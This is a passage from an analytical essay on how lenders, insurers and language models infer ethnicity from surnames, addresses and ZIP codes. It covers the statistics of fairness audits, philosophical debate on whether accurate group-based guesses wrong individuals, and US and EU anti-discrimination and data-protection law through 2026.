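The assumption can also fail when a surname is linked to income, as Gupta is among Asian Americans, because income affects approval. It also fails when the lender, or its software, guesses race from surnames. Suppose it approves 60% of people with names that are 70% A and 80% of people with other names, whatever their actual race. The true gap between A and B is then 12 points, which weighting would give exactly, but the surname method gives 33. The surname method would correctly reveal a problem but greatly exaggerate its size.

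#### Bounds

An auditor can report the range of gaps consistent with the data instead of a single figure. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, who showed in 2022 how to calculate such ranges. The method requires accurate probabilities of race but no assumption about how race, surname or location affects the decision.

The range can be very wide. In the example where approval depends on true group, the lender approved 660 of the 1,000 people labelled A. Because 300 of those 1,000 belong to B, the number of approved members of A could be from 360 to 660 among the people labelled A, and from 0 to 300 among the 3,000 labelled B. The approval rate for A is therefore between 36% and 96%. With the matching figures for B, the gap could be from 52 points in favour of B to 28 points in favour of A.

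An auditor can narrow the range by assuming more. If members of A never do better than members of B with the same label, the gap must be at least 7.2 points, the weighting estimate, and the auditor knows which group does worse. Better information about race also narrows the range, because fewer gaps are consistent with the data when people's race is nearly certain.

#### Asking people

The most direct remedy is to ask some of the applicants their race. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may invite applicants to state it voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer is used only to check compliance and won't affect the decision. A random sample of 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants in the example would measure the 20-point gap to within about 7 points, without guessing anyone's race.

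This assumes that the people who answer are like those who don't. If refused applicants were half as likely to reply as approved ones, approval rates among respondents would be 75% for A and 88.9% for B, and the gap would appear to be 14 points. Customers may also worry about how a company will use the information. A British government study suggested that trusted third parties could hold such data and run the tests, so that the company never sees anyone's race.

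With even a modest sample, an auditor could check how often BISG is wrong for this lender's customers and whether its errors are related to the lender's decisions. The auditor needs both facts to decide which estimator to trust.

### From lending to insurance

Federal regulators have since retreated from the policy behind the Ally case. In 2018, Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on discrimination in car lending, and Butler (2022) reports that the Ally order has ended. According to the CFPB's *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*, the agency amended its rules in April 2026 to state that the Act does not make lenders liable for disparities alone. Meanwhile, state insurance regulators have taken up the idea of testing with inferred race. They expect insurers to run the tests, whereas in lending the regulator usually ran them during an investigation.

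New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the letter encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting and pricing disadvantage protected groups. Insurers needn't collect race to do this and may infer it with "accepted statistical methodologies" of their choice.

Colorado's proposal is much more specific. A 2021 state law bans insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023, the state's insurance division published draft rules for testing life insurance. The rules were still in draft when Xin and colleagues wrote about them in March 2026.

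Under the draft, life insurers would infer each applicant's race every year from first name, surname and address, then compare approvals and premiums between the inferred groups, adjusting for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If a gap was statistically significant and above a set size, the insurer would have to find out which data contributed to it.

This closely resembles the procedure Xin and colleagues tested in North Carolina. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that the labels exaggerated the gap between Black and White voters by 28% but were almost exactly right for the gap between Hispanic and White voters. A 28% error could change whether an insurer near the limit passes.

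In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed an alternative that would let insurers choose their adjustments and their method of inferring race. It would also compare only people who got similar results from the insurer's model. That could expose unequal treatment by staff who depart from the model's recommendation. But if the model gave worse scores to applicants from mostly Black districts, the test would compare them with others who had equally bad scores, so it would not detect the gap the model had created.

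## Why an accurate guess can still do harm

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, asks what is wrong with a guess that the statistics support. Her example is a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave in 1995 at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington, the day before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat, apparently taking him for an attendant. The statistics supported her guess because nearly all the club's attendants were Black, while Franklin, who had been its first Black member, was still one of very few.

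The woman relied on a base rate, as a language model does when it guesses a trait from a district or a job. Such guesses can be right about most people and still do harm in several ways.

### Errors that keep hitting the same people

Suppose twenty lenders each guess applicants' ethnicity, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, every applicant can expect about four wrong guesses. If all twenty instead rely on the same district's base rate, they are just as accurate overall, but every lender is wrong about the same 20% of residents.

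Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* discusses a legal example with the same structure. One company owns 90% of the buses in a town, and an unidentified bus injures someone. A court that relied on market share alone would hold that company responsible for every such accident. A witness who is right 80% of the time is less accurate, but their errors don't all fall on one company.

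Repetition can also make a small mistake serious. One mistaken demand for a coat is embarrassing, but Bolinger argues that someone who meets such mistakes throughout life loses opportunities to be recognised as a person of high status and may change plans to avoid the next one. Language models could increase this repetition, because a single model can serve millions of people and different models learn from much the same text.

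### Guesses that harm when they are right

Some people deliberately leave out a trait. A job applicant may remove their name and photograph from a résumé so that the employer can't consider ethnicity. A correct guess defeats that choice, so this harm grows as models become more accurate. Leaving the trait out doesn't prevent the guess, because the base rate comes from other people's census answers and from what writers have published about the district or profession.

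Even silence about ethnicity can become a cue. Suppose half of a forum's users belong to a group that fears discrimination and never states its ethnicity, while half of the other users state theirs. The group then makes up two thirds of the users who don't state their ethnicity.

A correct guess about ethnicity can also lead to a wrong conclusion about an individual, if the decision-maker assumes that person matches the group's average. Kantharuban and colleagues saw signs of this in how chatbots described the neighbourhoods they recommended. When requests differed only in dialect, the chatbots stressed buses and subways to Black users and car access to Asian users, although all had stated the same transport needs. The chatbots also called neighbourhoods "chef-friendly" more often for Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" more often for Asian users. The researchers looked for each group's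 most distinctive words, so these examples don't show how common such descriptions were.

The economist Edmund Phelps described this use of averages in hiring in 1972. An employer who can't observe an applicant's productivity combines a test score with the average for the applicant's group:

> estimate = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

Reliability is 0 for a test that reveals nothing and 1 for a perfect test. Suppose it is 0.6 and two applicants score 80. If one belongs to a group that averages 70 and the other to a group that averages 60, the employer estimates the first applicant's productivity at 76 and the second's at 72. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because it doesn't require the employer to dislike the group. The estimates are correct on average, but if the second applicant's true productivity is 80, they still get a lower offer than the first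 and can't use the score to prove the estimate wrong.

The same thing can happen to groups with equal averages if the test is less reliable for one of them. If both groups average 60 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, a score of 80 leads to estimates of 72 and 66. The employer gives scores from the second group less weight, which hurts its strong applicants and helps its weak ones.

These gains and losses cancel out in the group's average. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain argued in 1977 that a group has not suffered discrimination as a group if its average pay matches its average output. They thought a gap in average pay between equally productive groups needed a further explanation, such as employers' dislike of risk. Even if they are right, an auditor who compares only averages will miss what happens to strong applicants.

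### Assumptions nobody can correct

The woman at the Cosmos Club said her assumption aloud, so Franklin could tell her that the attendants were all in uniform. A model that changes its answer because of a postcode often doesn't mention the postcode. The user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with, so they have no reason to correct the model by saying, for example, that they live there but have a good doctor.

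The decision-maker may not discover the mistake either. A lender that wrongly approves a loan finds out when the borrower stops paying, but it never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### How a guess can make itself true

A statistic may be accurate only because people act on it. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, they give the group fewer chances, and its members then have less reason to become qualified. Kenneth Arrow described this possibility in the early 1970s, and Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury analysed it in detail in 1993.

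A simplified version of Coate and Loury's model shows how this works. Residents of two districts, A and B, have the same abilities. Training for a job costs each resident between $0 and $10,000, with the costs spread evenly over that range, and getting the job is worth $10,000. Employers can't see who has trained, so they use a test. Of the trained applicants, 40% clearly pass and 60% get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 80% clearly fail and 20% get an unclear result.

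A bad hire costs an employer three times as much as a good one brings in. Employers therefore accept applicants with unclear results only if at least 75% of them are trained. Suppose employers believe 80% of A's residents and 40% of B's have trained.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained share that employers expect | 80% | 40% |
| Trained share among unclear results | 92% | 67% |
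| Employers accept unclear results | Yes | No |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a resident | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of residents who train | 80% | 40% |

Residents train if it costs them less than it is worth, so 80% of A's residents and 40% of B's do, exactly as the employers expected. Yet a trained resident of B has only a 40% chance of getting a job that a trained resident of A is certain to get, and the employers' accurate belief is the only cause of the difference.

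If the districts were equally large and employers ignored addresses, 60% of all applicants and 82% of those with unclear results would be trained. Employers would therefore accept unclear results from everyone, and in time 80% of B's residents would train too. But if fewer than a quarter of the applicants came from A, employers who ignored addresses would reject all unclear results, and training in A would fall instead. Coate and Loury showed that hiring quotas can also fail, because employers who must hire more people from B may lower their standards so far that training still isn't worthwhile, which keeps the employers' low opinion of B accurate.

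Police records can have a similar problem. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu cites a federal investigation in Ferguson, Missouri, which found that 92% of residents with open arrest warrants were Black. In 2015, a judge ordered the withdrawal of all warrants issued there before the end of 2014, because the police and the court had discriminated against African Americans. The warrants reflected the actions of officials as well as residents, and a program that learned from them could have sent the police back to the same people.

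### Gendler's dilemma

All these harms are reasons to act differently. Philosophers disagree about whether they are also reasons to believe something different.

Gendler thinks the woman's guess may have been reasonable, given who worked at the club and who belonged to it. To show that readers make such guesses too, Gendler introduces Franklin as the author of *From Slavery to Freedom* without at first mentioning his race, and bets that most readers have already inferred it. They are right about Franklin, but the title is a weaker cue than it seems. An online guide to the best books on the history of slavery discussed seven authors, none of them of African descent as far as Gendler could tell.

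People who refuse to use base rates lose information. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people whether insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. Many accepted this until they learned that the risk correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up, and then rejected the same figures. Gendler grants that it may be fair to spread the cost of insurance more evenly. But considering the figures and then deciding not to set prices by them is different from refusing to consider them.

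Knowing the statistics also does harm, according to Gendler, because the associations come to mind automatically even in people who reject them. In experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson, White students did worse on a test of self-control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a White one. The effect was larger in students with stronger automatic associations. Gendler concludes that being "both rational and equitable" seems impossible in a society structured by race.

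The psychological part of this argument is the weakest. Large studies have failed to reproduce related findings about mental fatigue, and a language model doesn't get tired of suppressing an association. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) also argues that people can know a statistic without it constantly coming to mind, if they arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers it. Software developers can often do this more simply by leaving the postcode out of the prompt.

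The woman at the club also had better evidence than Franklin's race. Suppose 95% of the Black men there were attendants, which makes the odds 19 to 1 that a Black man there was an attendant. Franklin was wearing a suit, and the attendants wore uniforms. If an attendant was a hundred times less likely than a member to be out of uniform, the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, a probability of about 16%. Her guess was then inaccurate because she ignored a strong cue. Gendler's dilemma remains when there is no such cue, which may well be the case with a short message to a chatbot.

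### Whether moral stakes affect what is reasonable to believe

Some philosophers deny that morality and rationality conflict in these cases. They defend moral encroachment, the view that the moral seriousness of a mistake can affect whether a belief is justified. Basu (2019) argues that the evidence a belief needs can change with the moral stakes, in *Radical moral encroachment*.

Bolinger applies the idea to acceptance, which means taking a claim for granted and no longer considering that it may be false. A program does something similar when it turns a 61% probability into a plain label. To test whether statistical evidence is good enough for acceptance, Bolinger compares the best action given the evidence with the best action if the claim were certain. If the two differ, a person should not accept the claim.

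Suppose the woman had been 95% sure that Franklin was an attendant, and that asking him would save her a minute if she was right. Asking would then be the best choice only if a mistake were less than 19 times as bad as losing the minute. Bolinger argues that the mistake is much worse than it looks, because it adds to a pattern that Black Americans face repeatedly. The woman should therefore have waited for someone in uniform, although asking would have been best if she had been certain.

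The same guess can be acceptable when a mistake would do little harm. Bolinger imagines a guest who takes Franklin for an attendant and walks over to order a drink. The guest knows that all attendants wear nameplates, so will notice any mistake before speaking. In another version, Franklin goes to a Halloween party dressed as an attendant. He has little reason to complain if someone hands him a coat, because he chose the costume and could easily have worn something else. People can't choose their race, and few choose a home address or a job for what it suggests about them.

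On Bolinger's account, even a correct guess can wrong someone, because the person who made it took an unjustified risk at someone else's expense.

The philosopher Sarah Moss extends moral encroachment to beliefs about probabilities. Suppose a visitor to a company where few of the women are managers overhears two women and thinks they probably aren't managers. Moss argues that people are often morally required to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a generalisation. If the visitor is required to do so here, a statistic can't rule out that these women are exceptions, so the visitor doesn't even know that they probably aren't managers.

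Basu also argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if nobody acts on it. One example is a security guard who believes a customer has stolen her handbag but hates the store and does nothing. Another is a waiter who believes a Black diner will tip badly and cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average. Basu asks readers to grant from the start that the waiter's belief wrongs the diner, so the example won't persuade anyone who doubts this. The statistic also supports less than the waiter thinks, because two groups can have different averages and still overlap so much that a guess about one diner is hardly better than a coin toss.

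Philosophers who think that beliefs can wrong people disagree about whether true beliefs can. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, cite Mark Schroeder's tentative proposal that a belief directly wrongs people only if it falsely diminishes them, which an accurate guess could not do. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues instead that a belief can wrong someone whether it is true or false, flattering or unflattering.

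### True statistics, wrongly applied

In *Beyond accuracy*, Jessie Munton (2019) explains the fault without giving morality any role in what counts as good evidence. She points out that people who believe a statistic also assume, usually without noticing, that it will hold in certain new circumstances. That assumption can be wrong even if the statistic is accurate.

The hiring example contains such an error. Employers may treat the 40% training rate as a fact about the people of district B, but the rate holds only while employers reject unclear results from B. It would rise to 80% if they accepted those results. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) notes that defenders of racial profiling and of affirmative action also project a past statistic into the future before they recommend anything.

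Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, adds that there can be good reasons to neglect a base rate. People who always match their beliefs to current proportions learn what those proportions are, but may find it harder to learn that they could be different. For example, an employer who has only seen B at 40% may not consider that 80% is possible.

Munton's explanation doesn't cover every harm. Someone who applies Central Harlem's current population figures to a current resident doesn't make the error Munton describes, but may still expose a trait the resident wanted to keep private.

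### The case for evidence alone

On the opposing view, only evidence determines what people should believe, and morality governs what they do about it. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, discuss someone who has stopped drinking and comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. This person is hurt if their partner concludes that they have relapsed, and is hurt in much the same way if the partner's confidence in a relapse merely rises from 10% to 80%.

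A stricter standard for outright belief can't explain why the rise in confidence hurts. A partner who smells wine also has good reason to become more confident. Enoch and Spectre conclude that any real wrong must lie in something connected with the belief, such as failing to ask for an explanation. Their argument is directly relevant to language models, which work with probabilities throughout.

Goodsell and Hawthorne test the idea by changing what follows from the guess. In their example, a union organiser visits a club like Franklin's, sees a man from her own marginalised ethnic group and assumes he is on the staff, as most people from that group there are. She introduces herself, hoping to recruit him, but he is an eminent scholar and a member of the club. She has the same evidence and makes the same mistake as the woman with the coat, yet it is far from clear that she has wronged him.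 This suggests that Franklin had more reason to resent the order than the belief behind it.

They also argue that morality could significantly affect justified belief only by affecting probabilities, which would conflict with the basic rules of probability. For example, suppose someone knows that 95 of the 100 Black men in a club are attendants but can't tell which. If morality required giving each man a 50% chance of being an attendant, the expected number of attendants would be 50, although the person knows there are 95.

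This is a strong objection to any view on which morality changes the probabilities themselves. It is less clearly a problem for Bolinger, who can leave the probability at 95% and restrict only what people take for granted. The two sides mostly support the same precautions for developers of language models, such as preserving uncertainty, having the model ask when that takes little effort, and not basing important decisions on weak guesses. They differ over an estimate that stays inside the model and affects nothing. Basu's argument might count against such an estimate, but only if a model can have beliefs in the relevant sense.

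### The triage case

In the ZIP code experiment, Gemini sent patients from poorer areas to the emergency room more often than patients with the same symptoms from richer areas. This is a good test of these arguments because the guess may have been accurate and its purpose may have been to help. The result also differs from the usual pattern in American hospitals, where research has mostly found that poorer patients get too little treatment.

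Wong acknowledges that it may be right to send patients who have no insurance or regular doctor to the emergency room. Advice to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who can't get an appointment, while American emergency departments must treat people whether or not they can pay. Doctors routinely consider such circumstances. Wong therefore claims only that Gemini treated patients inconsistently, not that it was wrong to send the poorer ones to the emergency room.

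Wong nevertheless gives four reasons why the behaviour is hard to defend. One is that a ZIP code describes a population, and the patient never mentioned any difficulty in getting care. This reason isn't enough on its own, because doctors use statistics about groups all the time. The size of the effect matters too. If a doctor who knew everyone's circumstances sent all patients without follow-up care to the emergency room and treated the rest alike, about 31% of patients from the poorer ZIP codes would have to lack follow-up care to produce Gemini's rates of 75.1% and 63.7%, even if nobody from the richer ones did. Wong has no data on access to care in these areas, so the study can't show whether Gemini's adjustment was too large.

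Wong also objects that Gemini made the adjustment silently. A doctor who takes access into account can say so, and the patient can correct a mistake. This objection is stronger because Gemini could have asked, "Can you see a doctor this week?" The answer would replace a guess about the area with a fact about the patient. Bolinger's test supports asking because the answer could change the best action. The view that only evidence determines belief also supports asking, because the answer is better evidence.

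Wong also objects that patients asked whether their symptoms were dangerous and got an answer shaped by a social judgment they hadn't requested. This objection seems weaker, because Wong's instructions told the models to recommend an action as well as rate severity, and where a patient should go can depend on more than the symptoms. When patients stated their circumstances outright, Gemini's recommendations changed but its severity ratings hardly did. Gemini may have given everyone the same medical judgment and then different practical advice.

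The remaining reply, which Wong considers the most decisive, is that anyone with these symptoms needs urgent examination. Gemini sent only 58% to 72% of patients from the richer ZIP codes to the emergency room, and poor access to care cannot justify sending the others elsewhere. If this is right, the guess made Gemini more likely to decide correctly for poorer patients, and the richer patients were the ones at risk. A developer could close the gap by making the model send fewer poor patients to the emergency room, but that would make it more dangerous.

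However, Wong did not have doctors determine the correct decision for this patient, and an urgent examination need not always take place in an emergency room. If a prompt appointment would have been enough, the poorer patients are harmed after all, because they would face unnecessary bills and long waits, and their local hospitals would be more crowded.

### When the guess helps

Fairness audits depend on guesses about race when nobody has recorded it. Auditors can avoid most of the harms above if they work with probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race, report only totals, and never show the guesses to the people who decide on applications. A data leak could still expose the guesses. The other problems return when someone needs a list of names. To compensate Ally's borrowers, for example, the regulator had to decide which of them probably belonged to a minority.

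High stakes can also favour a guess. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses cases where high moral stakes seem to make beliefs based on racial generalisations easier to justify. Suppose a flood hits a district where 20% of the residents speak mainly Vietnamese, and a rescue team must decide whether to bring an interpreter. Bringing one unnecessarily would waste a few hours, but someone could die if the team needed an interpreter and didn't have one. Bringing one is the best choice whether the share is 20% or 100%, so the team doesn't have to assume anything about a particular resident.

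Much locally relevant advice needs no guess about ethnicity. If a tenant's complaint about hook turns suggests that they live in Melbourne, a model can explain the tenancy law there and name the city it has assumed, so that the tenant can correct a mistake. The law depends on where the tenant lives, so the model isn't using the place as a proxy for a protected attribute.

Users sometimes do want advice that reflects their ethnicity, but models can serve even these users badly by sending nearly everyone in a group to the same few places. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, users told Llama 3.1 70B that they were Black and asked for a neighbourhood. The areas it recommended were home to just 7.8% of the Black population of the cities in the study, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half.

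Treating every group identically isn't always fair or accurate. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should and shouldn't be treated differently. Some questions were about facts, such as the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women, and others were about values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. The researchers found that common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising differences that matter. The questions name the groups, so a model can answer them without guessing who is asking. For example, it can explain the draft rule to any user, who will know whether it applies to them.

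## When the law forbids an accurate guess

Under both American and European law, a lender that treats applicants worse because of their ethnicity usually can't defend itself by showing that it guessed their ethnicity correctly. The two systems differ more when a model guesses ethnicity without being asked to. In the United States, the lender's intention often decides the case, and since July 2026 the federal rules on credit have covered only intentional discrimination. In the European Union, a company can break the rules on both discrimination and personal data without meaning to learn anyone's ethnicity.

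### Correct on average and still illegal

The US Supreme Court considered an accurate generalisation in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's water and power department required women to contribute about 15% more to their pensions than men, because women live longer on average. Many women die earlier than the average man, but they had to pay the higher rate too. The Court held that the department had discriminated by sex, because employment law protects individuals and the average may not apply to them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported it.

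A lender that guesses ethnicity from an address relies on two generalisations, one from district to ethnicity and one from ethnicity to the risk of default. *Manhart* suggests that the law forbids a lender to judge risk by ethnicity, even if the second generalisation is accurate. The lender may also be liable if it guesses the applicant's ethnicity wrong. The official commentary on the federal credit rules treats it as discrimination to refuse a mortgage because of the race of the property's neighbours, so a White applicant in a mostly Black district could complain.

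### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American law, disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It doesn't require hostility, and the Los Angeles department showed none. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and it had not shown that these requirements predicted performance.

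Suppose a lender's model lowers scores in districts with many past defaults, and it approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White ones. In a disparate-impact case, the applicants first have to show that the district adjustment causes the gap, but they don't have to prove that anyone considered race. The lender then has to show that the adjustment meets a legitimate business need, for which it must predict default. Even if the adjustment is accurate and meets that need, the applicants can win by showing that a less harmful measure, such as each person's own payment record, would work as well.

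When a lender uses a place as a proxy, its reason determines which kind of claim applies. Suppose two lenders refuse all applications from the same ten ZIP codes, one because most residents are Black and the other because the areas flood. The first has committed disparate treatment, even if race appears nowhere in its files. Applicants can challenge the second only with a disparate-impact claim. Because both lenders give the same refusal, applicants need other evidence to prove intent, such as internal messages or a list of ZIP codes that follows racial boundaries more closely than flood maps. For constitutional cases, the Supreme Court held in 1979 that a decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the effect on the group, so knowing about the effect isn't enough.

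### Why steering is an offence of its own

An estate agent can discriminate without refusing anyone a home. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also covers steering, which means guiding buyers toward or away from areas because of a protected trait such as race. Samad and colleagues point out that steering includes implicit and unsolicited recommendations. The buyer may end up with a good home and never learn which areas the agent left out, but the agent has still restricted the buyer's choice, and many such restrictions together keep a city segregated.

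This also affects who can sue. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black woman that it had no vacant flats but told a White man that it did. Both were testers who did not intend to rent. The Supreme Court held that the woman could sue because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information. The Court also let nearby residents pursue a claim that steering had deprived them of the benefits of an integrated community.

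Guessing correctly what buyers want is a weak defense for steering. An agent who shows Vietnamese buyers only Vietnamese districts, because earlier Vietnamese clients liked them, is still choosing by ethnicity. If a buyer asks to live near a particular temple, the agent can search by distance without guessing. Steering is normally disparate treatment, so it remains illegal even if the rules on disparate impact change. It is less clear how a court would treat an agent who passed on a chatbot's list without knowing that the chatbot had guessed the buyer's race from their current address.

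### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. A president can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court by executive order, so the agencies have changed their own rules and inspections.

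Bank supervisors acted early. In its July 14 bulletin *Fair Lending* (2025), the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced that its examiners would no longer look for disparate impact. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, removed the subject from its examination manual in late August, according to Reg Report's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025).

Other changes concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice deleted the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI rules in December 2025. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department did the same on July 24, 2026, with immediate effect. Most American hospitals receive federal money, so this change affects software that triages patients.

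In January 2026, the housing department, HUD, proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act. The proposal was still pending on August 10, when HUD (2026) added a plan to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules and opened another 60 days of public comment.

#### The new credit rules

The change that affects lenders most directly is in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 that took effect on July 21. The old rules stated that Congress intended an "effects test" (disparate impact), but the new ones state that the Act provides for no such test. Neutral criteria now break the rules only if they work as proxies for a protected attribute and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

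The CFPB bases its reading on the Act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race but doesn't mention effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, also forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs*. They add that under the Act, punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The CFPB replies that this wording could distinguish between degrees of intention, such as purposeful and reckless conduct.

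A 2015 Supreme Court ruling poses a harder problem for the CFPB. The Court applied disparate impact to the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending, although that section doesn't mention effects either. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. It says the credit Act contains nothing similar. Before the change, two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact under the credit Act, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more had assumed that it applied without deciding the question.

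The two sides also disagree about AI. Opponents argued that discriminatory intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB worries that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers and pushes lenders to consider race to avoid gaps between groups. Some lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to test their own decisions, as in the audits with BISG. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

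### What private suits and state law still allow

Refused applicants can still sue under the credit Act and argue that it covers disparate impact, but the regulation no longer supports that argument. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed one in Washington on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the other in Massachusetts on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump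 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Mortgage applicants have a stronger position because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, *Inclusive Communities*, still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. If HUD deletes its rules, applicants can still bring these claims, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that doing so could become harder. Under Title VI, by contrast, private plaintiffs have been unable to sue over disparate impact since 2001, so once an agency deletes its own rule, nobody can enforce one against the programmes it funds.

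Many states also have laws against disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Using a college's default rate is much like using a district's, because the lender judges one person by the record of others. The executive order also told the US attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides these state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

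### A district as a proxy in European law

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods, services and housing. It forbids direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and can occur without intent.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice applied the directive to a policy covering a whole district. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them, but below two metres elsewhere. The company blamed tampering and illegal connections. A shopkeeper in the district complained, and the Court held that the directive protected her even though she was not Roma. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but said the policy would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it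 because of the residents' ethnicity. Otherwise, the company had to show that the policy was necessary and proportionate. The Court doubted this, because the policy stigmatised everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with a meter.

### When a guess becomes protected data

European law also regulates the guess itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from collecting, storing, using or otherwise processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Religion, health and sexual orientation are among the other protected categories.

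In case C-184/20, decided on August 1, 2022, the Court of Justice held that the special protection covers data that reveal a trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and part of the declaration would appear online. That part included the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce sexual orientation even though the declaration didn't state it.

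In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 4, 2023), about Meta's collection of data on people's visits to other websites and apps, the Court went further and held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 4, 2024), the Court treated orders for medicines placed with a pharmacy through Amazon as health data. Customers might have been buying for someone else, but a certain probability that the medicines were for the customers themselves was enough.

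So a company can't escape the ban by arguing that the guess was wrong or that nobody asked for it. But none of the three judgments sets a minimum probability that a guess must reach before the ban applies. A partner's name is usually a much stronger cue than an address in Central Harlem, where a guess that a resident is Black is right about half the time. If the ban covered every address that hints at ethnicity, a courier would need an exception to deliver a parcel. A court could try to distinguish the courier, who only needs to find the door, from a lender whose model draws conclusions about residents. That is hard to do after *Meta*, where the court treated the company's aim as irrelevant.

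The law is clearer if the model writes "probably of Turkish origin" in an applicant's file. That note is personal data about ethnicity even if it is wrong. A wrong note also conflicts with the GDPR's accuracy requirement, and the applicant can demand a correction. An estimate that exists only in the model's activations is much harder to classify, and none of these cases involved one.

#### The AI Act's exception for bias tests

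To check whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need data on people's ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

To use the exception, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough to correct the bias. It must limit access to the data, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, share the data with no other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed the data. The exception doesn't permit anyone to use ethnicity in a lending decision.

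As adopted, Article 10(5) covers a bank that builds its own model but not one that uses a model it bought. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to users of AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. It also proposed postponing the Act's high-risk obligations, originally due in August 2026. A bank planning a test therefore needs to check the Act's current text. The bank may also lack the statistics for a formula like BISG, because France and Germany, for example, don't record ethnicity in their censuses.

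### One loan application under both systems

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan and writes in a free-text box where she lives and who employs her. As in the earlier worked example, the two cues together make it about 80% likely that she belongs to a particular ethnic minority, and she does. The lender's language model, which nobody told to consider ethnicity, reads the text and recommends refusing the loan. The lender follows the recommendation.

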